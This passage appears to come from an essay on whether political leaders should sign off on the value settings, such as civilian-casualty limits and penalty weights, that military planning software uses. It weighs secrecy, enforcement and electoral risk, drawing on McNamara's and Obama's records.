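Leaders have reasons to avoid writing their values down, one of which is that an enemy might learn them. If an enemy knew that a plan was allowed to kill at most 1,000 civilians, it could put a headquarters where an attack would kill 1,100. Governments can classify the values, but secrecy also kept the nuclear plans from many of the people who might have questioned them. A small group of cleared officials and legislators could inspect the values, and the government could publish only the date of the last review and who carried it out.

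Publishing the values wouldn't guarantee that planners use them. McNamara told President Johnson in a secret memo that the public standard of assured destruction did not describe how the United States would fight. Kaplan calls the public policy a device to limit the Air Force's requests for weapons. An inspector has to check the settings planners use, regardless of what ministers say in public.

A written value can also bind the leader who signs it. To get the Senate to ratify an arms treaty, Obama signed a letter promising to seek money to "modernize or replace" US bombers, missiles and submarines. He didn't regard this as a promise to buy new weapons. Republicans in Congress responded with a list of new weapons that would cost $1.3 trillion over 30 years. Giving leaders the right to change any value setting at any time would help, although opponents could still quote the old setting.

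The risk of losing votes is harder to remove. In the strait example, a minister who signs a penalty of 0.25 points has declared a foreign civilian's death half as bad as a soldier's. Some voters would find that callous and others too generous, so the minister has good reason to leave the number to a programmer. The software could withhold its ranking of plans until someone has approved the important settings, and show the predictions side by side in the meantime. The minister could still tell a deputy to sign, but legislators would at least know whom to question.
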